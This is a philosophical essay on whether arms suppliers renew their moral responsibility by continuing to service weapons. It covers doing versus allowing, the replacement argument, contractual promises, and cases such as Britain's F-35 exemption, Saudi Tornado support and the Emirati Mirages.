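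The last column concerns the objection that a seller who foresaw everything may be as culpable as a servicer, or more so. The argument should accept this. Distance usually mitigates a seller's responsibility because so much could still change after the sale. But a dealer who knows that the buyer means to bomb the town next month cannot appeal to that uncertainty, and has supplied something much more important than a repair. The argument is therefore limited to typical cases, in which servicers tend to know more than sellers because they are still involved when the bombing starts.

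### Invoices, decisions and new wrongs

If a supplier takes on new responsibility each time it continues its support, a company that bills monthly might seem twelve times as guilty as one that does the same work and bills once a year. That would be ridiculous, and anyone who thinks responsibility renews this way needs to explain why it does not follow.

Blame should not be added up act by act when all the acts contribute to the same wrong. Suppose that the jet could not have flown in December if the technicians had skipped any month's inspection. Each month's work was then necessary for the December raid and as central to it as the whole year's work, so adding up twelve monthly scores counts one raid twelve times. A month's contribution is therefore not always a twelfth of the year's, even though it is a twelfth of the work.

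Collins and de Haan's *Interconnected Blameworthiness* distinguishes the scope of someone's blameworthiness from its degree, roughly what a person is to blame for and how much. The paper is about members of groups that do harm, but the distinction also helps here. If a company keeps servicing the jets after the air force burns one town, and the air force then bombs a second, the scope of the company's blame includes the second town. If the company had stopped servicing the jets, it would not be to blame for the second town, or at least not for the same reason. The degree of blame may also rise, because the company now knows what the jets are used for. Sending another invoice would not increase the scope or degree of blame, because it neither contributes to further harm nor gives the company new information.

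So a supplier takes on new responsibility each time it contributes further to a further wrong and could have held back. This can happen without new facts. A company that knew from the start that its customer bombed towns, and kept supporting it every month, would be answerable for each new town bombed. But new facts can make it culpable to continue a contribution that was innocent before, so they matter a great deal for a contract signed in peacetime.

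Renewal also follows from Lepora and Goodin's view that we should judge acts by what one could expect at the time of acting. If a company sells a jet in the first year and repairs it in the eighth, we should judge the sale by what the company could have known in the first year and the repair by what it could have known in the eighth. Careful checks before the sale can therefore help defend the decision to sell, but not the later decision to repair. The company might reply that it had promised the repair in the first year and had no decision left to make. Whether such a promise can excuse the repair is a separate question.

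The seller's responsibility over time is less clear. Donohue raises a difficulty for her own theory. If I fail once to do what I should about another person's wrongdoing, it seems implausible that I am complicit every time that person repeats it. A jet may fly for thirty years, and it is similarly hard to believe that its dealer is as complicit in the last raid as in the first, even though the sale helped cause both. Perhaps the dealer's responsibility fades because later raids are harder to foresee. If so, the servicer differs from the seller in one more way, because each informed decision to continue renews its responsibility.

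### Taking part without making a difference

The argument so far relies on causal contribution, so it depends on facts that are hard to establish. If Saudi technicians could have done all the work themselves, the centrality of the British work drops towards zero. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle avoids this problem. Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* quotes its opening, "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate" in it. The principle applies however much or little difference the participant made.

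Kutz draws on the testimony of people who took part in the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. Kutz found that their sense of accountability rested on what they had done together, although there were hundreds of planes and any one crew might have thought the city would have burned without it. On this view, it hardly matters whether the jets at Taif would have flown without the British. If the technicians intentionally took part in the campaign, they and perhaps their employer are accountable for it.

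A technician certainly intends to have the aircraft ready for the day's flying, but may not intend to take part in what the aircraft are used for. The company will describe the shared aim as keeping a fleet airworthy, while a critic will describe it as bombing Yemen. Both descriptions fit the same work, so under Kutz's principle the technician's responsibility depends on which one captures what the technician meant to be part of. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) avoids some of this difficulty by widening Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough for blame, even if the participant makes no causal contribution. Lepora and Goodin agree that a helper need only know about the wrong, not join in it or share its purpose, but they still require the helper to contribute to it causally.

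Lawford-Smith's main objection is that Kutz makes too many people accountable for too much. She imagines a man called Manu, who knows that his workmates want to play rugby in the park and asks some picnickers to move out of the way. If there were something wrong with the game, Manu would plausibly share accountability for it. But Kutz's theory also seems to make the workmates accountable for what Manu does, even if he kicked the picnickers' plates and spat in their salad without their knowledge. The case for renewable responsibility doesn't depend on this part of the theory, because it requires only that the company answer for the air force's bombing, not that the pilots answer for everything the company's staff do.

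Lawford-Smith considers narrowing the theory in this way and finds that it still fails for consumers, who have no common project with the firms that make their clothes. Unlike a shopper, a company that services an air force's jets has agreed with the air force who will do which jobs and when. Her reason for setting Kutz's theory aside is therefore weaker for companies that provide continuing support.

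Katz shows that complicity can also require a causal contribution without requiring that the helper make a difference. Suppose that ten thousand people each throw a rock at a man, that all the rocks hit him at once, and that ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower made a difference, but it is odd to say that none of them helped to cause his death. Katz suggests treating each throw as a necessary part of the set of throws that actually killed him. By the same reasoning, two maintenance firms that both keep a fleet flying have both contributed, even if either could have done it alone. A rival who is merely willing to step in raises a different issue, the replacement argument. Katz concedes that a tiny contribution may give someone only a weak reason to refuse. The bolt factory that supplies the F-35 pool therefore contributes, but it bears little responsibility if nobody has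 told it anything and its share is minute.

Basing the argument on participation therefore makes it somewhat less vulnerable to uncertainty about the facts, but opens a dispute about intentions. For a company with thousands of staff on the customer's bases, the causal and participation arguments lead to the same conclusion. They differ when a supplier works closely with a customer who does not need it. That supplier looks much worse on Kutz's account than on Lepora and Goodin's.

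### Does stopping harm anyone, or only cease to help?

If a company brings its technicians home and the jets stop flying, the company may have harmed the air force or only stopped helping it. Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so which of these the company has done affects how strong a reason it needs to withdraw them.

McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) examines cases that are hard to classify because somebody actively removes a protection. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes the best-known case in detail. A person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy does harm. But if the firefighter moves the same net to catch two other people, the firefighter seems only to allow the jumper to die.

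According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan uses three factors to decide whether ending aid does harm or merely allows it: who provided the aid, whether it sustains itself or needs more from the provider, and whether it is already working. Ending aid merely allows harm if the person who ends it also provided it, and the aid either needs more from that person or is not yet working.

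Maintenance fits this description closely, because the company provides it and it takes more labour and parts every week. By McMahan's test, a company that stops sending them allows the jets to deteriorate. Switching the jets off remotely would be different, because a delivered, working jet belongs to the air force and needs nothing from the company to complete today's flight. Anyone on the ground killed because a jet protecting them suddenly failed would have a much stronger complaint against the company than if it had declined next month's shipment. How a company ends support can therefore matter as much as its decision to end it.

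Persson and Savulescu disagree with McMahan about when withdrawing aid counts as letting someone die. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), they argue that removing aid that is already working causes the death that follows, whoever owns the aid. They suspect McMahan of calling some withdrawals "letting die" because he already finds them permissible. Their example is Tony Bland, an Englishman in a persistent vegetative state. Doctors removed his feeding tube with the authority of Britain's highest court. In their view, removing the tube caused a change that led to his death, whereas not hanging a new bag of nutrition when the old one ran out would have been letting him die.

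That contrast is somewhat reassuring for arms suppliers. The two sides agree about a company that does not send the next shipment, which is like a nurse who does not hang the next bag, but they disagree about a company that recalls parts already in use. Persson and Savulescu would not conclude that the second company acted wrongly, because they find it absurd to suppose that nobody may withdraw aid they could acceptably have never given.

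Other philosophers put withdrawals in a category of their own. Timothy Hall, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, calls them denials of resources and thinks it matters a great deal who has a right to the resource. Support contracts make that hard to determine. A country waiting for an F-35 part, for example, does not own the part but has paid for access to a pool of parts. If an air force has paid for twenty years of maintenance in advance, withholding it in the eighth year looks more like taking something away than it would if the air force paid as it went.

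McMahan's cases also differ from the arms trade because the person who loses the aid, such as a net or a feeding tube, is the person who dies. When an arms company stops its support, the immediate effect is that the air force loses some of its ability to bomb towns. Nobody has a claim to help with bombing towns. The people a cut-off might harm are those the same jets protect, such as the residents of Saudi cities within range of Houthi missiles. If the jets were not there to shoot the missiles down, the Houthis would kill those residents and the company would, at most, have allowed it.

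Continuing support is harder to describe as merely allowing harm. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who began the modern debate, first wrote as if people did harm only by starting a harmful sequence of events. According to Woollard, she later accepted that someone also does harm by keeping a sequence going when it would otherwise have ended, because this begins a new stage of it. Repairs that keep a bombing campaign going come close to that, but the pilots still decide whether to drop the bombs, so the company's part is still complicity. Even so, a company deciding whether to stay is comparing deaths it would contribute to by staying with deaths it would fail to prevent by leaving. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, that favours leaving.

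It is uncertain how strongly this distinction favours leaving. McMahan himself warned that the intuitions behind it may seem less well grounded than we would like once we understand it better. Motive can also outweigh it. Woollard imagines someone who removes his own net from under a falling person because the heat might damage its expensive frame, and notes that many people would call this murder. A company that stopped maintaining a city's air defences to save money would deserve the same reaction. And if so many lives depended on the jets that staying was the lesser evil, the company would still be contributing to the bombing. Lepora and Goodin, as quoted in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, think it better to admit this than to deny "doing anything wrong at all".

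### Firms that sell and walk away

If servicing a jet brings more responsibility than selling it, a company that wants a clear conscience might deliver the jets, decline the support contract and never ask what became of them. It would then know less, be further from any raid and have no decisions left to make. It seems perverse for a moral view to reward this, because the air force would still have its jets and nobody at the company would be in a position to restrain it.

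The reply is that giving up control is itself a choice, and the company is responsible for it when it makes it. A seller who expects to have no influence after delivery should be more careful about the delivery, just as someone lending a car to a stranger should be more careful if they won't be riding along. The company's reason for walking away also matters. If it turns down a profitable support contract because it expects the buyer to bomb people, then it foresaw the bombing when it sold the jet. That company belongs in the last column of the table, with the highest score of the three.

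Similarly, a company that arranges never to hear from its customers again is to blame for its later ignorance, even though that ignorance is real. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a helper who could not possibly have known about a wrong bears no responsibility for contributing to it. This seems to excuse the company, but when it made the arrangement, it could have known its purpose.

A one-off sale also leaves the seller with some duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn her victim before he drinks from it in the afternoon. The philosopher Nathan Hanna argues that if she had to choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, she should warn him, because otherwise she will have killed him. On this view, failing to stop the effects of one's own past act is worse than failing to prevent an unrelated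 harm. But she could not drive over an unconscious stranger who blocked the only road to the victim's house, even if five people were about to drink from the pot.

A jet dealer is seldom as guilty as a poisoner, because the buyer might have used the jets well and chooses for itself whether to bomb. But if the dealer learns that the buyer is using the jets to bomb towns, it has a stronger reason to act than a company that never dealt with the buyer, provided it can still do something useful, such as refusing to sell that air force more jets or telling investigators what it delivered. However, there may be very little the dealer can do.

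This reply works best against a company that could have kept some control and chose not to. It has little force against a small dealer that never had technicians to send, sold a few jets in good faith to a government with a decent record, and heard nothing more. Such a dealer does have less to answer for than a manufacturer still servicing the jets during the bombing, and that is not a perverse result. Companies may still have an incentive to walk away, because journalists and campaigners can find a servicer's staff on the base more easily than they can trace a dealer who left years ago. That is a reason to scrutinize sales more closely, but it does not excuse the servicer.

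## Do the usual reasons for carrying on excuse a supplier?

A supplier can admit that its maintenance contributes to a bombing campaign and still think it ought to carry on. Suppliers, and the governments that license them, tend to say that another company would do the work anyway, that stopping would hurt people who have no part in the bombing, or that they must keep to a contract they signed. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be justified, so a good enough reason would justify the supplier in carrying on.

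### The claim that someone else would do it

In September 2014 the police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary who six months later offered Saudi Arabia spare parts and maintenance, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen (2020), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. On this argument, selling weapons to an oppressive or aggressive regime can be permissible if the sale leaves the regime's victims no worse off than they would have been without it. This is the replacement argument, the claim that supplying is harmless because another supplier would step in.

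The argument appeals most to consequentialists, who judge an act by the difference it makes, but others also find it hard to dismiss. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a soldier is about to murder twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim kills one of them. Many non-consequentialist philosophers think Jim may do it. They would object if the soldier asked Jim to kill someone from the next village, whom the soldier had no plans to harm, so it seems to matter that Jim's victim would die anyway. Victor Tadros changes the case so that the soldier means to kill only one villager, and offers Jim some jelly beans to do it instead. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. A company that takes an arms contract for profit, because a rival would otherwise have taken it, looks more like Jim in Tadros's version.

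Christensen points out that Jim has to kill the villager to earn his reward, while many exporters get what they want as soon as they have sold the weapons. If rebels blew up the shipment on the day it arrived, the exporter's plan would still have succeeded. This is less true of a company paid to keep jets flying. Its income may stop if the jets are destroyed, and may rise if the air force flies them more. The company therefore has a stake in the use of the jets that a one-off seller lacks, although, unlike Jim, it doesn't need anyone to be killed.

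Anyone who relies on the argument also needs evidence for it, and a rival's willingness to sell is not enough. An exporter would have to find out which products the regime wants, how many and when, whether rivals can deliver in time, whether their governments will license the sale, and what they charge. Price matters because if Britain undercuts the United States, the buyer has money left over for more weapons. Christensen thinks officials should start by presuming that a sale will make a difference, since buyers normally choose a supplier for an advantage in quality or price. It seems to him that an official who approves a sale without checking acts wrongly, even if the sale turns out to change nothing.

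British licensing often made this kind of checking impossible. An open licence issued in July 2015 let a British company sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Lewis and Templar report that some military equipment went to Saudi Arabia under a "white list", which meant officials in London did not have to examine each transfer, and that most of the services British companies provided there needed no licence. Without knowing what its companies were supplying, the government had little basis for concluding that their supplies made no difference.

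### An insult on top of the injury

Christensen's main reply is that even if the police would have got just as much tear gas at the same price from somebody else, the sale can still leave the victims worse off, because it can add an "expressed harm". People suffer an expressed harm when they reasonably take someone's conduct to mean that their interests hardly count, and the insult makes their lives worse. The exporter need not hold that attitude. An exporter might sell only when it expects the sale to change nothing, but the protesters cannot see its intentions. They see a country selling weapons to the people who attack them, and have little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

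Even if a rival's sale would have been just as insulting, a supplier can add to the insult by making offers and sending invitations to arms fairs. If Britain makes the sale, the United States does not, but both can make offers, and each offer is a further insult. On this view, Hammond's promise to help the Saudis in every practical way short of combat could have harmed people in Yemen even if the Saudis had never asked for a spare part.

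I would not put much weight on this reply alone, and neither does Christensen, who says that an expressed harm is not decisive against a sale. The insult of knowing who serviced the aircraft must usually be small compared with the loss of a house or a child. It also depends on the victims finding out, so a supplier could avoid it by working in secret. Christensen answers that there are strong separate reasons for openness in the arms trade, such as exposing corruption. Those are good reasons to reject secrecy, but this argument shows only that a secret supplier is guilty of concealment.

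He also sketches, but does not pursue, another reply that seems to me stronger. A company that arms a regime for profit, on the grounds that others would do so anyway, is treating the victims' bad situation as an opportunity. A funeral director also profits from other people's misfortune, but by making it easier to bear, whereas the arms company profits by contributing to it. If that is disrespectful, it wrongs the victims even if it changes nothing for them or they never hear of it.

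### Replacing a supplier that is already there

The replacement argument depends on the claim that another supplier would step in, which is usually weaker for support than for a first sale. An air force buying its first modern fighter can choose between American, European, Russian and Chinese types. Once it has bought 72 Typhoons, it needs people who know the Typhoon, parts that fit it, and a company with the design data to approve a structural repair. The manufacturer and its partners have most of these. A rival would have to hire away the technicians, obtain the data or start from nothing, as Iran did with its F-14s.

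Even a supplier that will eventually be replaced can make a large difference in the meantime. Suppose an air force flies 100 raids a month, and losing its maintenance company would cut this to 40 for six months, until another company had learned the work. By staying, the company makes possible 360 raids that would not otherwise have happened. The argument that "someone else would do it" is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how soon and how well another company could do the work.

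Some suppliers, however, can be replaced within weeks, such as a company that teaches English to trainee mechanics or one that supplies ordinary washers. Customers of cloud providers may also be able to move quickly. The Israeli military unit whose access Microsoft cut off in 2025 reportedly moved its data elsewhere. An existing supplier's advantage over a replacement therefore has to be shown for the particular service, and it shrinks as the customer trains its own people.

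A supplier also has trouble arguing both that a rival would replace it and that stopping would be disastrous. If a rival can take over smoothly, there will be no disaster, and if nobody can, the supplier is making a difference. The British government came close to making both arguments in defending its exports of F-35 parts, though it had a way to reconcile them. According to the High Court's *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), Britain is the only supplier of many parts that the F-35 cannot operate without, including ejection seats and tail sections. The government argued that withdrawing them would do great damage to Britain's allies, but that Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the war in Gaza. On this argument, Israel would use its other aircraft instead. That may be true, but it needs evidence about what the F-35 was doing that the other aircraft could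 not, just as a claim about a rival supplier would need evidence.

The argument that someone else would supply anyway excuses every supplier if each can point to another. Britain and France could each justify supplying because the other would, though the victims would be better off if both refused. The International Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in 2007, in a case brought by Bosnia against Serbia. It held that a state accused of failing to prevent genocide cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would not have been enough, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. The ruling concerns a special duty of states and does not apply to a company servicing jets, but its reasoning carries over to any group of suppliers that could stop a campaign together, provided there is some real prospect that the others would join in.

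### Crashes, influence and bystanders

Stopping support can also do harm, and a supplier that pulls out without considering this may deserve blame for the harm that follows. An aircraft that misses its inspections can crash and kill its crew or people on the ground. This gives a supplier of parts that prevent crashes a serious reason not to stop suddenly.

The danger of crashes is a much weaker reason for staying indefinitely, and it bears mostly on how a supplier should leave. An air force that has lost its technicians can ground its jets, and if it flies them anyway, it has chosen the risk. The supplier can reduce the danger by giving notice, handing back aircraft in a safe state rather than half dismantled, and continuing to send warnings about known faults. A warning that a fuel pump may catch fire does little to help a bombing campaign, unlike an engine overhaul. Some safety work does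 keep jets in the air, however, and a supplier could reasonably disagree with its critics about where to stop.

A supplier might also stay because it hopes to restrain its customer. BAE Systems' technicians on Saudi bases could, in principle, see what was happening and raise concerns that a foreign campaigner could not. An adviser who talks an air force out of a raid will rarely announce it, so the absence of public successes doesn't prove that there were none. But we can at least ask whether the supplier has made such influence possible. The British government told the High Court in 2017 that it judged the risk of Saudi violations partly on information from its own staff in Saudi Arabia and from BAE Systems personnel. Lewis and Templar found that the Ministry of Defence had given its staff there no guidance on reporting possible violations of the laws of war. Staff without instructions may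 still report what they see, but a government that relied on their presence to restrain the Saudis would surely have told them what to look for.

Customers can also influence suppliers. When Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating alleged corruption in a BAE Systems contract with Saudi Arabia, the Saudi authorities threatened to stop co-operating against terrorism. The office's director dropped the investigation after security officials warned him of a "real risk to British lives on British streets". The House of Lords upheld his decision in 2008. The case gives some support to the claim that falling out with a customer can endanger innocent people, but it also gives reason to doubt that a long relationship mainly gives the supplier power over the customer.

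The harm to other users of the same equipment is a harder reason to dismiss. If a supplier cannot cut off one customer without cutting off everybody, people who have done nothing wrong may lose something they need. Britain faced this problem with the F-35.

### Britain's F-35 exemption

After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the start of Israel's war in Gaza, British officials began reviewing every licence for military exports to Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, went to court that December to challenge the government's refusal to suspend the licences. Until the following summer, officials judged that Israel was committed to complying with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. In July 2024 they changed their minds, mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the effect of the war on civilians, though they also had concerns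 about how Israel was fighting.

Under Britain's export criteria, the government must refuse a licence if it finds a clear risk that the equipment might be used to commit or help commit a serious violation of international humanitarian law. The foreign secretary advised that finding such a risk was "the only conclusion available to him". On 2 September 2024 the business secretary, who decides on licences, suspended those for equipment that might be used in Gaza. He exempted parts for the F-35 programme, unless they could be identified as going to Israel.

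Britain is one of eight partner countries in the F-35 programme, and Israel is a customer. Spares go into a shared pool, so British officials could not generally tell which ones would end up in Israeli jets. But new Israeli aircraft would certainly contain British parts. The defence secretary had advised in July that Britain could not stop supplying Israel without disrupting the whole programme, and that even a brief disruption would have a "profound impact on international peace and security". He called the F-35 a significant part of NATO's defences against Russia. He warned that without enough F-35s, the alliance would struggle to control the air and could face a long land war with much higher casualties.

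Al-Haq then challenged the exemption. It proposed that Britain tell the pool's managers not to send British-made parts to Israel, or try to persuade the other partners to stop supplying it. The High Court rejected both ideas in June 2025. Keith Bethell, a retired air vice-marshal responsible for the subject at the Ministry of Defence, gave evidence that such a change would need the partners' consensus. The security-cleared lawyer who argued Al-Haq's side in a closed hearing accepted that Britain could not keep its parts out of Israel alone. British officials had held informal talks with the programme's managers since early 2024, and the judges agreed that there was no realistic chance of persuading every partner. The minister therefore faced "the blunt choice" of accepting the exemption or leaving the programme. The court found his decision rational and refused Al-Haq permission to bring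 its claim.

If the defence secretary was right, this is a much better excuse than the ordinary commercial ones. People in the Baltic states would have had reason to complain if Britain had weakened their defences to withhold a few parts that Israel might have obtained elsewhere or managed without. But much of the evidence was secret, and the court recorded that Al-Haq could not and did not challenge the assessment of how important the programme was. So the judges did not have to choose between rival estimates of how much damage a suspension would do, or how long it would last.

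The government also examined the harm of stopping much more closely than the harm of carrying on. Al-Haq complained that ministers had worked out the consequences of suspension without estimating how grave or how likely violations in Gaza might be. The High Court acknowledged that the secret evidence contained no such estimate beyond the finding of a clear risk, but thought the minister could rationally believe that no estimate would have changed his mind. This may be enough in a court, which asks only whether a minister's reasoning was irrational, but to justify carrying on morally because stopping would do more harm, a person needs at least a rough idea of both harms. If leaving an ally less well defended is a case of allowing harm, while supplying a part for a raid contributes to doing it, then showing that stopping would do slightly more harm would not be enough to justify carrying on.

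Britain also had more options over a longer period. It could not redesign the programme in September 2024, but it had helped to set the rules, and the partners had signed an updated memorandum as recently as 2021. A government in this position could press for a way to exclude a customer, plan a gradual withdrawal of some parts, or refuse to join the next programme on the same terms. An emergency can justify carrying on for a while, but it is a weaker reason to keep an arrangement that will lead to the same emergency again.

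### What the judges left open

The Court of Appeal ended *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025) on 12 November by refusing permission to appeal. Al-Haq had argued that the courts could examine Britain's treaty obligations because the export criteria refer to them. The judges refused permission mainly on the narrow ground that the minister had made an exception to the criteria rather than applying them. The 2021 statement introducing the criteria had allowed for "specific measures" in specific cases. Because the criteria had not been applied, there was no domestic policy through which the courts could examine the treaties.

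The High Court had gone further and held that the treaty questions were not for a British court. In case it was wrong about that, it also said it thought the government's reading of international law was tenable, meaning reasonable to hold, but it declined to examine the matter in depth. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether it would have drawn the line between ministers and judges in the same place, but it did say that weighing national security against the assessment of Israel's conduct was a matter for the government.

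So neither court decided that the exemption complied with international law, as Al-Haq pointed out afterwards. Neither decided whether Israel had committed genocide or war crimes in Gaza. The High Court also declined to decide whether there was a significant risk that the exports would facilitate crimes, and left any future criminal cases to prosecutors and the criminal courts. It considered only the September 2024 decision, not later events in Gaza.

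Al-Haq's lawyers at the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) interpret the result more broadly. According to GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses permission to challenge decision* (2025), the judges confirmed that Israel could cross "no red lines" that would have stopped the supply. The Court of Appeal came close to this. It described the government's case as essentially that the need for the exemption outweighed the risk of Israeli violations, whatever that risk was, and held that "the view could be taken" that it always would. But the court was ruling on whether ministers could rationally think so. In an earlier decision quoted in the judgment, one of its judges noted that the government had not argued that the risks of suspension could never be outweighed. GLAN is right that the courts did not identify a red line, though they did not find that none could exist.

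An exporter cannot cite the case as proof that it did nothing wrong, because the judges held that elected ministers were entitled to make the decision, and ministers could still have made it badly. The High Court also remarked that suspending the parts would not remove the grave risk to life in Gaza. This is very probably true, but no single supplier can be expected to remove the whole risk, and each still has to justify its own contribution.

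### Promises to keep going

Some suppliers have promised in advance not to stop. The best-documented example is Al Yamamah, the programme under which Britain sold Saudi Arabia its Tornados. Lewis and Templar published extracts from a secret agreement between the two governments, signed in 1986 and still in force when they wrote. It committed Britain to keep personnel available in Saudi Arabia for the "arming and support" of the Tornados during armed conflict, and did not specify whether the conflict had to be authorised or lawful. The Ministry of Defence accepted the commitment against the advice of Foreign Office officials, and Parliament never saw it.

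A more recent example is Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that the terms forbid the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if its use of the technology breaks their own rules for customers. A company that did so would reportedly face financial penalties and legal action. Israeli officials reportedly wanted these terms because they feared that employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw over abuses in the occupied Palestinian territories. Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service, and that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks. The full contract is not public, so it is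 unclear how Google's statements fit with the reported terms.

Suppliers have a respectable case for keeping such promises. A country that buys jets or moves its records to a supplier's computers makes itself vulnerable, and would be foolish to do so if the supplier could leave whenever its managers disapproved of something. If suppliers treated their contracts lightly, governments might turn to less scrupulous ones or build everything themselves. The promise may also have been decent when the supplier made it, since Saudi Arabia needs air defences and Israel's ministries need somewhere to store tax records.

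But a promise cannot give someone permission to wrong a third person. Suppose I promise to lend my neighbour a ladder, then learn that he means to burgle the house across the road. If I lend it to him anyway, the owner of that house is entitled to complain, because she was not a party to the promise and gave up nothing by it. Likewise, two governments cannot sign away the claims of people in Yemen not to be bombed unlawfully, nor can the parties to a cloud contract sign away the claims of Palestinians.

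Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to help with a wrong binds at all. Margaret Gilbert holds that agreements create obligations whatever their content, although stronger considerations can outweigh them. On either view, the supplier should not assist a serious wrong, but on Gilbert's it may still owe the customer an explanation, and perhaps some help in moving to another supplier. It would be odd for the supplier to owe much compensation when the customer's own conduct made it impossible to keep the promise without assisting a wrong.

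Contracts matter more when the facts are in doubt. A company with no contract might reasonably turn down work because of a worrying news report, but one that has promised twenty years of maintenance should investigate first, ask the customer for an explanation and perhaps suspend only the work most closely connected to the alleged wrong. So a contract can raise the amount of evidence needed before a supplier stops, without obliging the supplier to continue once the evidence is strong.

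Suppliers are also freer to limit their support than the wording of their promises suggests. BAE Systems withdrew its staff from work with cluster bombs, and partly from squadrons in combat, despite the 1986 commitment. The National Audit Office reports that the main British programmes for the Saudi armed forces run on five-year cycles, and that the current cycles began in 2022, about seven years into the bombing of Yemen. Whatever Britain owed the Saudis under the older cycles, it had a chance to ask for different terms when it started the new ones.

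### Does the responsibility move back to the signing?

A supplier bound by a strict contract might say that it made its only real decision when it signed, and that since then it has only been doing what the contract requires. If so, continuing to supply the customer would add much less to its responsibility. This excuse depends on whether the contract leaves the supplier able to stop. Google and Amazon could still close an account tomorrow, although under the contracts they signed they might then lose a lawsuit and a great deal of money. Each time they learn something serious about how the customer uses their services, they can decide again whether to accept that loss. A small subcontractor that would go bankrupt if it broke its contract has a partial excuse, because we do not usually expect people to ruin themselves to avoid a minor contribution to wrongdoing. A company worth more than a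 trillion dollars would find that harder to argue.

Sometimes a supplier gives up its power to withhold support. A manufacturer might hand over its design data, its stock of spares and every software key, so that the customer never needs the manufacturer again. Its responsibility would then depend on what it could have foreseen at the handover, much as we blame a drunk driver for drinking before the drive even if he could not control the car by the time he crashed. In the F-35 programme, Britain has given up the power to refuse only Israel, so its responsibility for that limitation goes back to the agreements it made with its partners. It has kept the power to leave the programme, though it would lose a great deal by leaving, and it remains responsible for how it uses that power.

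Signing such a promise can itself be wrong, especially if someone has warned of the danger. Foreign Office officials advised against the wartime commitment in 1986, so the British government could not later claim that nobody had thought of the problem. If the reports about Nimbus are accurate, the terms were written for cases where the companies might want to suspend service on moral grounds. A company that accepts such a clause has been warned that it may have to keep providing service despite moral objections, so it should investigate its customer more carefully before signing than a company that can leave at a month's notice.

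Responsibility for signing the contract does not replace responsibility for later support as long as the supplier can still stop. A company that signs recklessly in the first year and helps to bomb a town in the eighth is to blame for the bombing only once, but it cannot use the contract to justify its part to the people who lived there. The contract also undermines the defence that the supplier stays in order to restrain its customer, because the customer must believe that the supplier might leave, and the supplier has promised in writing that it won't.

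## Must permission to support a weapon be reviewed when facts change?

European rules encourage governments to review permission to support a weapon when facts change, but do not clearly require it. A supplier that has promised such support usually has its government's permission to provide it. Before officials license an arms export, they look at who is buying, what the weapon can do and how the buyer's forces behave. They may do this only once, although the support can continue for decades and through wars that nobody foresaw. If a supplier becomes responsible again each time it decides to carry on, one might expect its permission to need renewing too.

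### The Emirati Mirages

Lighthouse Reports and GLAN, the legal group that later acted for Al-Haq, investigated French support for the United Arab Emirates' Mirage jets. Guyot, Favier and Hedges (2021) write that in 1986 the French authorities licensed the aircraft probably used in the Tajoura strike, along with the services connected to it. They explain that most post-sale services have no separate licence because officials approve them together with the weapon. They argue that no assessment could anticipate the risks over such a long period. This is hard to dispute, since the Libyan civil war that the Emirates joined began decades after the licence was granted.

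The date of sale is uncertain. According to Arabian Aerospace's *One careful owner*, the Emirates bought 36 Mirages in 1986 and ordered another 32, of a newer version, in 1998. They later upgraded 30 of the older jets to the same standard, so a Mirage over Tajoura could have come from either order. Rouget, in *The French firms servicing UAE's Mirage jets*, dates the sales contracts to the 1990s. Even an official deciding in 1998 could not have assessed a war that began years later.

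It is also uncertain whether a Mirage carried out the strike. Rouget reports that the UN panel investigating it did not identify the aircraft, although the details of the attack, including the use of precision-guided missiles, pointed to an Emirati Mirage. A confidential source told the panel that Mirages of this type were flying from two bases inside Libya. Satellite pictures also showed Emirati Mirages at an Egyptian base about 90 kilometres from the Libyan border in August 2019 and May 2020. The evidence that the jets were taking part in the war is therefore good, but the evidence that one of them carried out this attack is weaker.

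On 18 November 2019, four and a half months after the strike, the Emirates announced new contracts for the fleet. Forrester (2019) reported a contract of about $490 million for Dassault to upgrade the jets and a smaller one for Thales to maintain the pods they carry. Rouget estimates the total, including work by MBDA, at about €784 million. By the time of the announcement, the international press had reported some of the UN panel's findings about Tajoura.

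These contracts make it harder to blame everything on an old licence, because the companies made a new decision in 2019, whatever French officials had approved in 1986 or 1998. They agreed to improve the jets as well as keep them flying. The government may have made a new decision too. The French prime minister's office told Rouget's outlet, Mediapart, that its licences for maintenance contracts specify the country where the work takes place, which suggests that officials approved at least some of the maintenance separately. If they did so in 2019, the problem was their decision to approve it after reviewing the facts. French licensing deliberations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

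The prime minister's office also argued that the work did not breach the UN arms embargo on Libya, because the embargo covers arms and assistance for Libya and the companies worked only inside the Emirates. Frédéric Mégret, a law professor at McGill University, told Mediapart that one could distinguish repairing the landing gear of a plane that might be used in Libya from selling Libya a plane, but that it was very hard to say where the boundary lies. He was also unsure what Dassault should have done, since it could not know which jets would go to Libya. It might have had to choose between leaving altogether and withholding only some of its work. A company in that position could at least ask the customer where the jets were flying before agreeing to upgrade them.

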